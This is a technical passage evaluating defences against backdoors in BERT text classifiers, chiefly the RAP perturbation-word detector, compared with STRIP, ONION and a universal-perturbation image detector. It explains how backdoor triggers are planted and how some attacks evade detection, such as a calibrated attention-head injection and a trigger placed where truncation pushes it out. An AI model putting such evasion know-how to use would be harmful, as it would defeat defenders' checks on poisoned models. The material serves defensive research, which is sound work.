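Yang and colleagues acknowledge that one can normally claim only that a trigger works on real inputs from the other class. They extend this claim to every input the model would otherwise assign to that class, arguing that attackers want strong backdoors and that triggers also worked in texts of random words.

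Neither argument establishes the assumption. The triggers failed on some real IMDB reviews and on a few of the random texts. The random-word experiment also tested the wrong inputs. In the numerical example, the proof requires the trigger to work within a distance of 0.225 of each spam message. Neighbouring words are typically at least 0.77 apart, so hardly any other real text lies that close, and the assumption mostly concerns vectors that correspond to no text.

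Random tests are poor at finding worst cases. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) reports that only a small fraction of randomly sampled perturbations change an image's classification, even when a carefully chosen one does. A trigger could keep working across thousands of random texts and still fail under a perturbation found by training the RAP word. The assumption is even weaker when later fine-tuning erodes the backdoor or the trigger is a sentence structure that an added word can disturb.

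### The analogy with universal perturbations

Yang and colleagues do not test whether $2a\,\sigma(\delta)/b<\delta$ holds for any of their models. They argue that the condition is easy to satisfy because researchers have found very small perturbations that make a network misclassify every input they are added to. In that case, $\delta$ is large and $\sigma(\delta)$ is extremely small.

The studies that the RAP paper cites found weaker effects than the theorem needs. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) searched for a single pattern that changes a classifier's label for most images. Patterns with about 4% of the length of an average image changed the label of 82% to 90% of new images, depending on the network. The theorem needs every clean input of the protected class to lose at least $\delta$ of confidence, including the 10% to 18% that kept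 their labels. Some of these may have lost a lot of confidence, but the label counts don't measure that. Wallace and colleagues found trigger phrases that are small only in their number of words, since each word adds a full-sized embedding.

The analogy also leaves out half of the condition. Substituting the definition of $b$ and rearranging gives

$$\frac{\delta}{\sigma(\delta)}\;>\;\frac{4a}{\tfrac12-\sigma_2}\,G.$$

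The left side is the average rate at which the least affected legitimate message loses probability along the perturbation. In the numerical example, the right side is $6.6\,G$, so legitimate messages must lose probability more than six times as fast as the steepest rate at any clean spam message. A smaller perturbation does not remove this requirement. A model that reacts strongly to tiny changes in legitimate messages may react just as strongly to changes in spam, which makes $G$ large and $b$ small. The condition fails if the filter is about equally sensitive on both classes.

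Classes can differ in sensitivity. Wallace and colleagues also attacked three models that judge how two sentences are related. The five most effective single words lowered accuracy by about 89 percentage points on average when the second sentence followed from the first, but by only 8 to 19 points when the sentences contradicted each other. These figures come from counting labels, not measuring rates of change, but they suggest that the imbalance the theorem needs could exist for one choice of protected label and be reversed for another.

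### What survives as an explanation

If all the theorem's conditions held, some perturbation would separate clean and triggered inputs perfectly. The trained RAP word does not always do so. On the Jigsaw dataset of toxic comments, 6.1% of comments with an Embedding Poisoning trigger passed as clean even at a false rejection rate of 6.2%. This does not contradict the theorem, because training may have missed a better perturbation. Where RAP makes almost no errors, the experiments directly show that a good RAP word exists for the tested inputs, but not that it works for the reason given in the proof. A model's very high confidence on triggered inputs could also separate them from clean ones.

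A weaker version of the argument is sound. If a trigger keeps the output above one half throughout a neighbourhood, a perturbation within that neighbourhood lowers the output of a triggered input from 0.99 by less than 0.49. If the output also changes smoothly, a much smaller perturbation lowers it by much less. This is a reason to keep the RAP word's perturbation small, as the upper bound in RAP's loss is meant to do, but it doesn't establish how small the perturbation must be.

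The theorem is less informative about the strength of the backdoor. Its assumption that the trigger always works sets a minimum strength, and Yang and colleagues take the theorem to mean that RAP works well once an attack is strong enough. Above that minimum, however, greater confidence on triggered inputs makes the condition harder to meet. In the table above, lowering the highest triggered probability from 0.99 to 0.60 doubles the permitted length, because the probability doesn't have to fall as far to reach one half.

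A later theorem for image classifiers links strength to detection more directly. Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *CBD*, scan a whole model before use by adding random noise to one image from each class and recording how often the model gives each label. They average these shares over the images and take the largest as the model's score. A backdoor with a small, robust trigger tends to raise the score, because noise carries some clean images into the region that the attacker's label occupies. The method is certain to detect the backdoor if

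$$\text{trigger size}\;<\;\nu\,\big[\Phi^{-1}(\pi)-\Phi^{-1}(s)\big]$$

where $\nu$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $s$ is the score above which the detector raises an alarm, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The robustness $\pi$ is the share of noisy copies of a triggered image that keep the attacker's label, taken for the image where this share is lowest. With $\nu=0.5$ and $s=0.6$, the guarantee covers triggers up to size 0.51 if $\pi=0.90$ and up to 0.90 if $\pi=0.98$.

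The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, an exact result about normally distributed noise, so it needs no first-order approximation. A researcher who knows the trigger can also estimate $\pi$ by running the model on noisy images. Xiang and colleagues did this for random-pattern triggers of size 0.75 or less on four image datasets. Their guarantee covered between 40% and 98% of the attacks, and the detector caught between 72% and 100%. The theorem does not apply to RAP, which examines individual texts and uses a trained word instead of random noise.

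## RAP on sentiment and toxicity classifiers

Because the theorem's conditions are hard to check, the evidence for RAP is mainly experimental. Yang and colleagues published the first experiments in 2021, comparing RAP with STRIP and ONION on 15 backdoored classifiers. RAP missed a smaller share of triggered inputs than either of the other methods on all 15 classifiers, and fewer than one in 500 on 11 of them.

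### The classifiers and the attacks

All the classifiers were versions of BERT-base, a standard language model at the time. The IMDB, Yelp and Amazon datasets contain reviews of films, businesses and products, labelled positive or negative. The other two datasets, Twitter and Jigsaw, contain tweets and online comments labelled offensive or inoffensive. The attacker's label was "positive" for reviews and "inoffensive" for the other texts, and the defender protected the same label.

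Yang and colleagues backdoored each dataset's classifier in three ways: BadNet with a rare word, BadNet with a sentence, and Embedding Poisoning. They poisoned 10% of the training examples that did not already have the attacker's label. They inserted the trigger only once per test text, because a single trigger is the hardest to notice. The attacks succeeded on 96.3% to 100% of triggered inputs. On clean texts, the backdoored classifiers performed within about half a percentage point of clean classifiers.

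The defender trained the RAP word on the validation set. The paper calls this set small, but it ranged from about 2,000 reviews for IMDB to 360,000 for Amazon. RAP made more errors on IMDB than on the other two review datasets. IMDB's small validation set may have contributed, but IMDB also has the longest texts, and the experiments do not separate the two possible causes.

### Error rates

The table gives the false acceptance rate (FAR), in percent, when the defender allows a false rejection rate (FRR) of 1% on the validation data. The STRIP column gives the range over all three attacks, and the last column gives the range over the two that use a rare word, BadNet-RW and Embedding Poisoning (EP).

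| Dataset | RAP, sentence | RAP, BadNet-RW | RAP, EP | STRIP, all attacks | ONION, sentence | ONION, rare words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB | 1.35 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 1.1–27.8 | 99.2 | 6.6–7.7 |
| Yelp | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 31.0–48.0 | 99.5 | 3.5–3.6 |
| Amazon | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 1.4–23.0 | 100 | 4.8–5.4 |
| Twitter | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 10.7–87.9 | 93.6 | 52.2–55.9 |
| Jigsaw | 0.08 | 0.00 | 9.67 | 68.8–82.8 | 98.7 | 27.2–27.7 |

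On IMDB, the sentence trigger made the classifier label about 12,000 negative reviews as positive. RAP missed about 160 of them, STRIP about 3,300 and ONION nearly all.

RAP did poorly only on Jigsaw comments with an Embedding Poisoning trigger, missing almost a tenth of them. It missed at most 0.08% with the other two attacks on Jigsaw and at most 0.52% with Embedding Poisoning on the other datasets, so neither the dataset nor the attack alone explains the result. However, RAP missed more triggered inputs with Embedding Poisoning than with BadNet-RW on each of the five datasets. The Embedding Poisoning trigger may be less able to override strongly worded text because the attack changes only one vector, whereas BadNet-RW retrains the whole model.

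The comparison on Jigsaw slightly favours RAP because it had a higher false rejection rate (FRR), wrongly flagging between 1.3% and 1.6% of clean test comments, against about 1.0% for ONION. That difference is too small to change the ranking. Even at a stricter setting, with a test FRR of 0.9%, RAP missed 12.9% of comments with an Embedding Poisoning trigger, while ONION missed 27.2%.

### Why STRIP missed more

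STRIP often replaces a lone trigger word. Even at the 60% replacement rate that worked best against rare-word triggers on Yelp, the trigger remains in only about eight of 20 copies.

Sentence triggers are more fragile because changing a few words in the middle can disable them. The IMDB trigger sentence has 14 words. If STRIP replaces each word with a probability of 5%, the whole sentence stays intact in about half of the copies, and at 40% in fewer than one in a thousand. This probably explains why 5% was the best replacement rate for sentence triggers on four of the five datasets. A rate that low also leaves clean texts almost unchanged, so the model's confidence on them stays high too.

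Yang and colleagues tried replacement rates from 5% to 90% and reported STRIP's results at the best rate for each dataset and attack. A real defender has no triggered inputs to use in choosing the rate, so STRIP would probably perform worse in practice than the table shows.

High initial confidence alone is unlikely to explain RAP's success against Embedding Poisoning on Twitter. STRIP's best replacement rate there was 5% for all three attacks, which is less than one word in an average tweet of 17 words. With so little changed, STRIP's score mostly reflects the model's initial confidence. STRIP missed 88% of the tweets with an Embedding Poisoning trigger, so the model was apparently no more confident about most of them than about many clean tweets. RAP missed only 0.18% with the same attack.

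### Why ONION missed more

Because ONION has trouble with triggers that read naturally, it missed at least 93.6% of the inputs with a sentence trigger on every dataset.

ONION dealt much better with rare words in reviews, missing between 3.5% and 7.7%. On tweets and comments, its error rate rose sharply because many offensive words are also rare. If a comment contains the trigger "mb" and an insult, ONION may delete both. This disables the backdoor but also removes the word that made the comment offensive, so the classifier labels the remaining text inoffensive and the comment still gets through.

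A more aggressive threshold can make ONION miss more triggered reviews. On IMDB, it missed 7.7% of reviews with a BadNet-RW trigger at the 1% setting but 10.1% at the 5% setting, because it also deleted more of the words that express the reviewer's opinion. RAP avoids this problem because it adds a word and leaves the original text intact.

### Running costs

RAP runs the classifier twice for each input it checks, while STRIP with 20 copies runs it 21 times. Most of ONION's computation goes to perplexity calculations, each of which Yang and colleagues treat as roughly equal to one run of BERT. By that measure, ONION needs about 231 runs for an average IMDB review but only 19 for an average tweet.

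These figures count computation, not waiting time. A graphics processor can handle STRIP's copies in parallel. If the defender wants RAP to skip the second run for inputs outside the protected class, that run must wait until the first has produced a label. Skipping reduces the average computation, so if half of all reviews come out positive, RAP needs an average of 1.5 runs per review.

Before deployment, the defender also has to train the RAP word. The IMDB validation set has about 1,000 positive reviews, so five training passes take about 5,000 runs of the model. Calculating the gradients takes roughly as much computation again, and recording the original probabilities and setting the threshold adds about 2,000 runs. The total is equivalent to about 12,000 classifications, while STRIP would need about 20,000 to score the same reviews and set its threshold. This rough estimate supports the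 paper's statement that RAP's preparation is not a great burden compared with its competitors'. The total rises if the threshold comes out negative and the defender has to train the word again.

A defender who protects several classes has to train a word for each one, but each input still needs just two model runs. The first run gives the predicted label, and the second uses only the word for that label.

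### Limits of the design

The 2021 experiments used only one model, BERT-base, and tasks with two labels. The defender also always protected the label that the attacker had targeted. RAP checks only inputs that receive the protected label. If an attacker wanted to make the model classify good reviews of a rival's product as negative, a defender who protected "positive" would never check the triggered reviews. Protecting both labels would solve this but would cause false alarms in both classes.

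Every trigger in these experiments was a fixed word or sentence. Yang and colleagues argue that their reasoning also covers triggers that vary between inputs, but they did not test any. The attackers also did not try to evade RAP. Chen and colleagues later measured much higher error rates for some attacks when users had fine-tuned the model before deploying it.

The main results give one error rate per classifier and don't show how much it varies between training runs, so it's hard to tell whether the 9.67% on Jigsaw is typical of Embedding Poisoning on that dataset or the result of one poorly trained RAP word.

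### Reruns from 2025

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran over 3,000 experiments with 16 of the defences on image classifiers. They found that a defence's effectiveness varied substantially with the test setup.

Two 2025 reruns of RAP used conditions fairly close to the original. Both tested BERT on SST-2, a set of short film-review extracts, with rare-word triggers, but they led to opposite conclusions about ordinary data poisoning.

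Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) found in *Reformulation is All You Need* that RAP stopped few of the attacks that used the trigger word "cf". They also tested the sentence "I watch this 3D movie" as a trigger and repeated both attacks with RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on AG News, a dataset with four topic classes. The table gives their results in percent.

| Model and dataset | Trigger | Attack success without RAP | Attack success with RAP | Clean accuracy without RAP | Clean accuracy with RAP |
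| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, SST-2 | Word | 100 | 92.4 | 91.0 | 86.6 |
| BERT, SST-2 | Sentence | 100 | 44.0 | 91.3 | 67.9 |
| RoBERTa, AG News | Word | 98.9 | 34.7 | 92.8 | 26.4 |
| RoBERTa, AG News | Sentence | 100 | 10.1 | 93.1 | 26.0 |

Jiang and colleagues do not report the FRR or FAR, so their figures are not directly comparable with those from 2021. They also seem to have used only 277 test texts, since every percentage is a multiple of 1/277.

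The accuracy on AG News suggests that they applied RAP differently from the original method. RAP does not change the classifier's predictions, so it can lower accuracy only if flagged clean texts count as errors. The four classes are equally large, and the original method would check only articles that receive the protected label, about a quarter of the total. Even if it flagged all of them, accuracy would still be about 68%.

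An accuracy of 26% is about what we would expect if the detector checked every article. Suppose the protected label is "world" and the model confidently labels an article "sports". The probability of "world" is already near zero and can hardly fall further, so the detector flags the article. It would flag nearly all articles from the three other classes for the same reason, leaving only the protected class.

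This does not explain the result for the word trigger on SST-2, where accuracy fell by only four points. A negative threshold might explain it, because RAP would then flag only texts whose probability rose by more than a certain amount, and most triggered texts and most clean texts would pass.

*Pruning and Malicious Injection* (2025) reports that RAP worked against ordinary data poisoning on SST-2 but gives no error rate. The original training settings sometimes produced a negative threshold, so the researchers raised the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.05 and increased $\lambda$, the weight on drops that are too small, until the threshold was positive. Jiang and colleagues mention no such adjustment, which could explain the different outcomes.

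*Pruning and Malicious Injection* introduces an attack that RAP mostly failed to detect. BERT combines information from different words through parallel units called attention heads. The attacker replaces the least important head with one trained separately to respond to the trigger. The attack succeeded on 99.7% of triggered SST-2 texts, and RAP missed 69% of them. Across two sizes of BERT and two datasets, RAP missed between 69% and 73%. The researchers do not report RAP's FRR. They also chose "mb" as the RAP word, although it was on their list of possible triggers, which may have affected some results.

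The attack's design probably explains why RAP fails. When the trigger is present, the new head adds a fixed amount to the score of the attacker's label and leaves the other scores unchanged. The attacker keeps this amount just large enough to change the label, because STRIP could detect a larger one more easily. The rest of the text therefore still affects the output, whereas RAP relies on the trigger overriding it.

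Suppose a spam message has a score of −4 for "not spam", and the trigger adds 6. The new score of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.88. If the RAP word lowers the score by 1.5, the probability falls to 0.62. That drop of 0.26 is typical of a clean message, so RAP doesn't flag the spam. With an ordinary backdoor that raised the score to 7, the same 1.5 reduction would lower the probability by only 0.003, and RAP would flag the message.

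## How bounds, threshold and position affect detection

A defender using RAP must choose the two bounds, the weight $\lambda$, the detection threshold, the length of training and the position of the RAP word in the text. Yang and colleagues systematically measured only the effect of the threshold. A later replication compares two training lengths. The advice on bounds and position is based on reasoning rather than systematic measurement.

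### The lower and upper bounds

Yang and colleagues normally train the RAP word to lower the model's output probability on clean inputs by 0.1 to 0.3. For models that a user downloads and then fine-tunes, they use 0.05 to 0.2, because they expect fine-tuning to weaken the backdoor. They argue from their theorem that the defender has a lot of freedom in choosing the lower bound, $c_{\text{low}}$, and that smaller values should work better as long as they are not close to zero.

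They don't report testing this advice. They changed the bounds and the models together, so their results don't show how either pair of bounds would have performed on the models tested with the other pair. Later work has mostly copied the first pair, 0.1 and 0.3, which are the defaults in the toolkit OpenBackdoor and in *Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks* (2023).

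The theorem does not clearly favour a small $c_{\text{low}}$. Its condition is easier to meet when the least affected clean input loses more probability per unit of perturbation length. For example, a clean message with a score of 3 has a probability of 0.95. Lowering that probability by 0.05 requires a score reduction of 0.77, or 0.065 of probability per unit of score. Lowering it by 0.3 requires a reduction of 2.37, or 0.127 per unit. If the score falls in proportion to the perturbation's length, the larger drop meets the condition more easily.

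A more intuitive argument for mild bounds is that a strong RAP word could overcome the trigger. The table compares the same clean message with a triggered message that scores 4.5 (probability 0.989) under a fairly weak backdoor. The comparison assumes that the RAP word lowers both scores equally.

| Score reduction | Clean message's drop | Triggered message's drop | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
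| 0.5 | 0.028 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| 1.5 | 0.135 | 0.036 | 0.099 |
| 2.5 | 0.330 | 0.108 | 0.222 |
| 4.0 | 0.684 | 0.367 | 0.317 |
| 5.0 | 0.833 | 0.611 | 0.222 |

If $c_{\text{low}}$ is close to zero, training can stop at the first row, where ordinary variation between texts could hide the difference of 0.021. If $c_{\text{low}}$ is very high, training has to make the word so strong that the triggered message also loses most of its probability. A high $c_{\text{up}}$ allows this without requiring it. In this example, the difference is largest when the clean message loses about 0.63 in probability, roughly twice the default upper bound, so the default looks cautious.

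Detection depends on how much clean messages vary as well as on the size of the difference. Suppose one clean message has a score of 6, higher than the triggered message's 4.5. It loses less probability than the triggered message at every strength in the table, so no choice of bounds would let the detector flag the triggered message and pass the clean one. Milder bounds improve the ranking only if the trigger resists a weak RAP word better than a strong one. That is plausible for a trigger that overrides the rest of the text, but testing it would require an experiment in which only the bounds change.

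Setting $c_{\text{up}}$ too low causes a different problem. The word affects some clean texts much more than others, and a narrow range can't accommodate this variation. Training then weakens the word to keep the most affected texts within that range, so the least affected ones lose almost no probability.

### The weight λ and negative thresholds

Even the default range can be so narrow that no single word satisfies it on every text. The table shows three clean messages with scores of 1, 3 and 5, and two possible RAP words, one that lowers every score by 1.5 and another that lowers every score by 3.

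| Starting probability | Drop with the milder word | Drop with the stronger word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.731 | 0.354 | 0.612 |
| 0.953 | 0.135 | 0.453 |
| 0.993 | 0.023 | 0.113 |

With the milder word, the last message's drop is 0.077 below the lower bound and the first message's is 0.054 above the upper bound. With the stronger word, no drop is below the lower bound, but the first two exceed the upper bound by a total of 0.46. When $\lambda=1$, the loss is 0.13 for the milder word and 0.46 for the stronger one, so training selects the milder word. When $\lambda=10$, the shortfall counts ten times as much, which raises the milder word's loss to 0.83. The stronger word's loss stays at 0.46, so training selects the stronger word. This change raises the smallest of the three drops, which limits how high the threshold can be, from 0.023 to 0.113.

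If the threshold comes out negative, the defender could set it slightly above zero instead of retraining. But if the RAP word raised the model's confidence in 4% of clean texts, the detector would wrongly flag at least that 4%. Retraining with a larger $\lambda$ can avoid this, but it strengthens the word's effect, which may also lower the model's confidence in triggered texts.

Increasing $\lambda$ does not always help. If no clean text exceeds the upper bound, the second term of the loss is zero and $\lambda$ only scales the remaining term, so the best embedding stays the same. In that case the word probably needs more training or a higher learning rate. *Pruning and Malicious Injection* raised both the learning rate and $\lambda$ to get a positive threshold, so we can't tell which change was responsible.

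### The detection threshold

Yang and colleagues measured the false acceptance rate (FAR) at four preset false rejection rates (FRRs). The table gives the FAR, in percent, for six of their tests. In the last test, the attacker used RIPPLES on a model for Amazon reviews, and the user then fine-tuned that model on IMDB.

| Dataset and attack | FRR preset to 0.5% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
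| Jigsaw, Embedding Poisoning | 12.9 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 6.1 |
| Jigsaw, sentence | 1.28 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| IMDB, sentence | 1.94 | 1.35 | 1.04 | 0.77 |
| IMDB, Embedding Poisoning | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Twitter, Embedding Poisoning | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| IMDB after fine-tuning, RIPPLES | 17.6 | 8.9 | 5.9 | 3.2 |

Suppose a detector receives 100,000 clean texts and 1,000 triggered ones, all classified as the protected label. For Embedding Poisoning on Jigsaw, if the preset FRR is raised from 0.5% to 5%, the detector catches 68 more triggered comments and raises about 5,300 more false alarms, or 78 for each extra catch. For the sentence trigger on IMDB, the same change catches only 12 more reviews, with about 340 more false alarms for each. For RIPPLES after fine-tuning, it adds only about 31 false alarms per extra catch, because the 0.5% setting missed so many triggered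 reviews.

The first increase in the allowed false-alarm rate often helps the most. On Jigsaw, raising it from 0.5% to 1% reduced the FAR for the sentence trigger from 1.28% to 0.08%, and further increases barely lowered it. On most of the 15 classifiers in the main experiments, RAP missed almost no poisoned inputs at the 1% setting, so a defender would have had little reason to accept more false alarms.

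Across the 15 classifiers, a preset FRR of 0.5% produced an actual FRR of 0.43% to 0.88% on new texts, and a preset of 5% produced 4.5% to 6.2%. Jigsaw had the highest rates at both settings. The match is much worse with only 16 clean examples per class. In *Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks*, a preset of 5% produced actual rates from 0.1% to 15.2%.

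No threshold works well if clean and triggered inputs have similar drops. The area under the curve (AUC) measures this overlap as the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The same few-shot study reports an AUC between 0.51 and 0.66 for RAP in 24 of 25 tests, and at those values the choice of threshold would make little difference. However, some of these values conflict with the study's error rates. In one test, RAP flagged 1% of clean texts and missed 18.6% of triggered ones, which implies an AUC of at least 0.80 if both measurements used the same inputs, but the study lists 0.58.

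Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, tested RAP with OpenBackdoor, whose default FRR setting is 1%, and found false-alarm rates far above that. These rates cover all clean texts, including those outside the protected class. The table shows their results for rare-word triggers on SST-2, AG News and the hate-speech dataset HSOL.

| Dataset | Classes | Clean texts flagged | Triggered texts missed |
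| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 | 2 | 3% | 91% |
| HSOL | 2 | 48% | 4% |
| AG News | 4 | 75% | 34% |

The sign of the threshold could explain this pattern, as it could in Jiang and colleagues' rerun. If the threshold is positive, a detector that checks every text would flag nearly everything outside the protected class, which is three quarters of AG News or half of a balanced two-class dataset. If it is negative, the detector would pass those texts along with most triggered ones, as on SST-2. Cui and colleagues conclude that RAP finds most triggered texts but also rejects many clean ones. If this explanation is right, most of the rejections on HSOL and AG News came from texts outside the protected class, which should not have been tested.

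### Training length

In the replication by Shaik, Ceron Viveros and Addluri (2022), *Backdoor Attack against NLP models with Robustness-Aware Perturbation defense*, the FAR was 96.5% after five passes of training the RAP word and 16.5% after 15. The FRR was 4.1% in both cases.

The default of five passes in OpenBackdoor may therefore be too few for some models. The number of passes is a poor measure of how much training has occurred, because the number of updates per pass depends on the size of the dataset. With batches of 32, five passes over IMDB's roughly 1,000 positive validation reviews update the embedding about 160 times, while five passes over 20 examples update it five times. A defender can check whether training has gone on long enough by looking at how many of the clean drops have reached $c_{\text{low}}$, which requires no triggered inputs.

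### The position of the RAP word

Yang and colleagues put the RAP word at the start of the input so that BERT doesn't cut it off when truncating the text to 512 word pieces. If the defender inserted the word at a random place in a review of 1,000 word pieces, BERT would cut it off about half the time. The model would then receive the same text twice, the drop in output probability would be zero, and the detector would flag the review even if it was clean. Putting the RAP word first also keeps it from splitting a trigger sentence.

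No published work appears to compare positions for the RAP word. *Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks* also puts it first, for the same reason, and OpenBackdoor's documentation lists the word but not its position. A word at the start of a review may affect the output more or less than one beside the review's strongest opinion, but training can adjust the word's embedding to compensate, as long as the position stays the same.

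Putting the RAP word first creates a possible loophole in long texts. BERT reads a limited number of word pieces, so inserting one at the start cuts off the last one it would otherwise have read. An attacker could place a one-piece trigger in that last position. In the first run, the trigger would make the model label the spam "not spam". In the second run, the RAP word would push the trigger out, the probability of "not spam" would drop sharply, and the detector would classify the message as clean because of the large drop. The defender can prevent this by cutting every long text to one word piece below the limit before the first run, so that both runs include the same part of the message.

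### The attacker's trigger

The attacker chooses where to put the trigger, and most text backdoors work at any position. *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* (2024) reports that attackers find it hard to restrict a backdoor to one position by poisoning data. In an experiment it describes, a trigger learned at the end of texts also worked at the beginning. Attackers who poison a public dataset have a reason to vary the position anyway, because a fixed position can make the trigger easier to spot. *BFClass* (2021) found that when the word "director" served as a trigger at a fixed position in 0.5% of the training texts, it appeared there about 20 times as often as elsewhere. Random positions hide this pattern but require slightly more poisoned data.

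Position can affect how well a trigger works. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) trained models with the trigger at one position and tested it at others. In one test, a trigger learned at the end of texts succeeded on 99% of them when placed at the end, 68% when placed at the start and 35% when placed at random. A trigger learned at the start succeeded on 93% of texts when placed there, but on only 47% when placed after the tenth word.

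RAP moves a trigger from first to second place in a text. If that weakens the trigger, the probability falls and the detector is more likely to pass the text as clean. The study did not test a one-word shift, which is much smaller than a ten-word shift, and it measured attack success rather than detection.

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) suggest in *ParaFuzz* that such shifts contributed to RAP's poor results on 24 backdoored classifiers from TrojAI, a backdoor-detection competition. Some of these classifiers respond to the trigger only in the first or second half of a text. RAP caught fewer than 20% of triggered inputs on 22 of the 24 classifiers, and 33% and 93% on the other two. Yan and colleagues also blame thresholds computed from too few clean examples, but they did not test the two explanations separately.

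Adding a word at the start seems to shift the trigger too little to be the main cause. In a 100-word text, it moves a trigger out of the first half only if the trigger was the 50th word, and it never moves one out of the second half. In the same study, RAP also caught only 11% of IMDB reviews with an Embedding Poisoning trigger, although that attack does not restrict the trigger's position. Yang and colleagues caught over 99% with the same attack and dataset.

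The number of triggers could also affect detection, since several copies may resist the RAP word better than one. Yang and colleagues used one trigger per text, except for RIPPLES, where they needed two to keep the attack success rate above 90% after fine-tuning. They did not vary the number within a single attack. More triggers do not always strengthen an attack. Cui and colleagues tested two attacks, POR and NeuBA, that plant backdoors in a general language model before a user adapts it to a task. On HSOL, using three triggers instead of one raised POR's success rate from 11% to 68% but lowered NeuBA's from 80% to 64%.

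Truncation can also remove the attacker's trigger. A text that loses its trigger this way counts towards the FAR only if the classifier mistakenly gives it the protected label. If RAP then passes the text, it counts as a missed triggered input, even though the trigger was not in the model's input.

A rough calculation suggests that this matters on IMDB. The rare-word attack failed on 3.7% of triggered reviews, and the classifier mislabels about 7% of clean reviews. If truncation caused all the failures, and the classifier mislabelled the truncated reviews at its usual rate, about 0.29% of the triggered reviews labelled positive would contain no visible trigger. RAP missed 0.20% of the triggered reviews labelled positive at the 1% setting, so truncation could explain all of its misses with that attack. It can't explain most of the 1.35% that RAP missed with the sentence trigger.

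## Universal perturbations for detecting triggered images

With images, a defender can add a faint pattern to the pixels instead of inserting an extra word. In *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations*, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2021) compute one such pattern from 300 clean images. They add it to each incoming image and compare the model's labels with and without it. The pattern changes the label of most clean images, so the detector flags any image whose label stays the same.

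### Computing the perturbation

The pattern is a universal adversarial perturbation, a single small change that makes a classifier mislabel most images. Let $f(x)$ be the label that the model gives to image $x$, and let $X$ be the set of 300 clean images. Xue and colleagues write the search for the pattern $\eta$ as

$$\min_{\eta}\ \|\eta\|_\infty \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x_i+\eta)\neq f(x_i)\ \text{ for every } x_i\in X$$

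where $\|\eta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel. Small patterns rarely change every label, so the algorithm by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, on which the method relies, settles for less. The defender fixes a size limit $\xi$ and a target share of changed labels, then proceeds as follows:

1. Start with a blank pattern, $\eta=0$.
2. Add $\eta$ to the next image in $X$. If this changes the label, move on to the following image.
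3. Otherwise, find the smallest further change that gives the image a different label, and add that change to $\eta$.
4. Cut back any pixel of $\eta$ that exceeds $\xi$.
5. Go through the set again until the share of changed labels reaches the target.

The result is a small pattern but not necessarily the smallest, and processing the images in a different order produces a different one.

### A label change as a coarse probability shift

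Like RAP, the detector runs the model twice per image. RAP's loss keeps the probability drop on clean inputs between two bounds, whereas the label test only requires a drop large enough to make another class more probable than the original one.

Suppose the pattern lowers the probability of a clean image's label from 0.99 to 0.55. RAP would classify the image as clearly clean because the probability drops by 0.44, but the label test would wrongly flag it because the predicted label stays the same. If the probability for a triggered image falls from 0.99 to 0.60, the label test correctly flags it, while RAP with a threshold of 0.06 would classify it as clean. The label test therefore tolerates much more disturbance of the trigger, but it needs a stronger perturbation to avoid flagging clean images.

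The test also has no upper bound on the drop. A pattern that takes clean images from 0.99 to 0.01 does as well as one that barely changes their labels. Only the limit on pixel changes keeps the pattern mild, and that limit doesn't measure the pattern's effect on the model's output.

Because the detector flags exactly the images whose labels survive, its false rejection rate (FRR) follows directly:

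$$\text{FRR}=\Pr\,[f(x+\eta)=f(x)]=1-\text{share of clean labels changed}$$

If a pattern changes the labels of 95% of clean images, the method rejects the other 5%. This false rejection rate (FRR) covers clean images of every class, because the method has no protected label. The defender also has no threshold to adjust afterwards, so an FRR of 1% requires a pattern that changes the labels of 99% of clean images.

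Finding a pattern that changes the label of nearly every clean image is difficult on large tasks. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues limited each pixel's change to 10 on a scale of about 250. Their patterns changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels of new images, depending on the network, which would mean an FRR of 6% to 22%. They computed these patterns from 10,000 images. When they used only 500, the share for one network, GoogLeNet, fell from 79% to just over 30%, so a detector would wrongly flag nearly 70% of clean images. The 300 images that Xue and colleagues use may be enough only for tasks with far fewer classes.

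### Detection rates and false alarms

Xue and colleagues tested their method on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and GTSRB (traffic signs). They used 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images from each dataset. The table gives their results in percent, with STRIP for comparison.

| Dataset | Classes | Attack success | Triggered images flagged | Clean images flagged | Triggered images flagged by STRIP | Clean images flagged by STRIP |
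| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 99.47 | 99.63 | 9.34 | 63.40 | 32.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 99.77 | 99.76 | 10.18 | 96.32 | 10.43 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 97.89 | 99.91 | 1.15 | 73.95 | 11.20 |

The detector missed less than 0.4% of triggered images on each dataset, but it wrongly flagged about 10% of clean images on the two ten-class datasets, well above the 1% or 5% usual in tests of RAP and STRIP.

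The comparison with STRIP is fairest on CIFAR-10, where both methods had almost the same false-alarm rate. STRIP missed 3.7% of triggered images there, while the universal perturbation method missed 0.2%. STRIP did much worse on the other two datasets, where the triggers were very faint. Xue and colleagues explain that laying another image over a faint trigger can destroy it. A defender can preset STRIP's false-alarm rate, so its 32.60% rate on Fashion-MNIST partly reflects the choice of threshold.

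### Clean images of the favoured class

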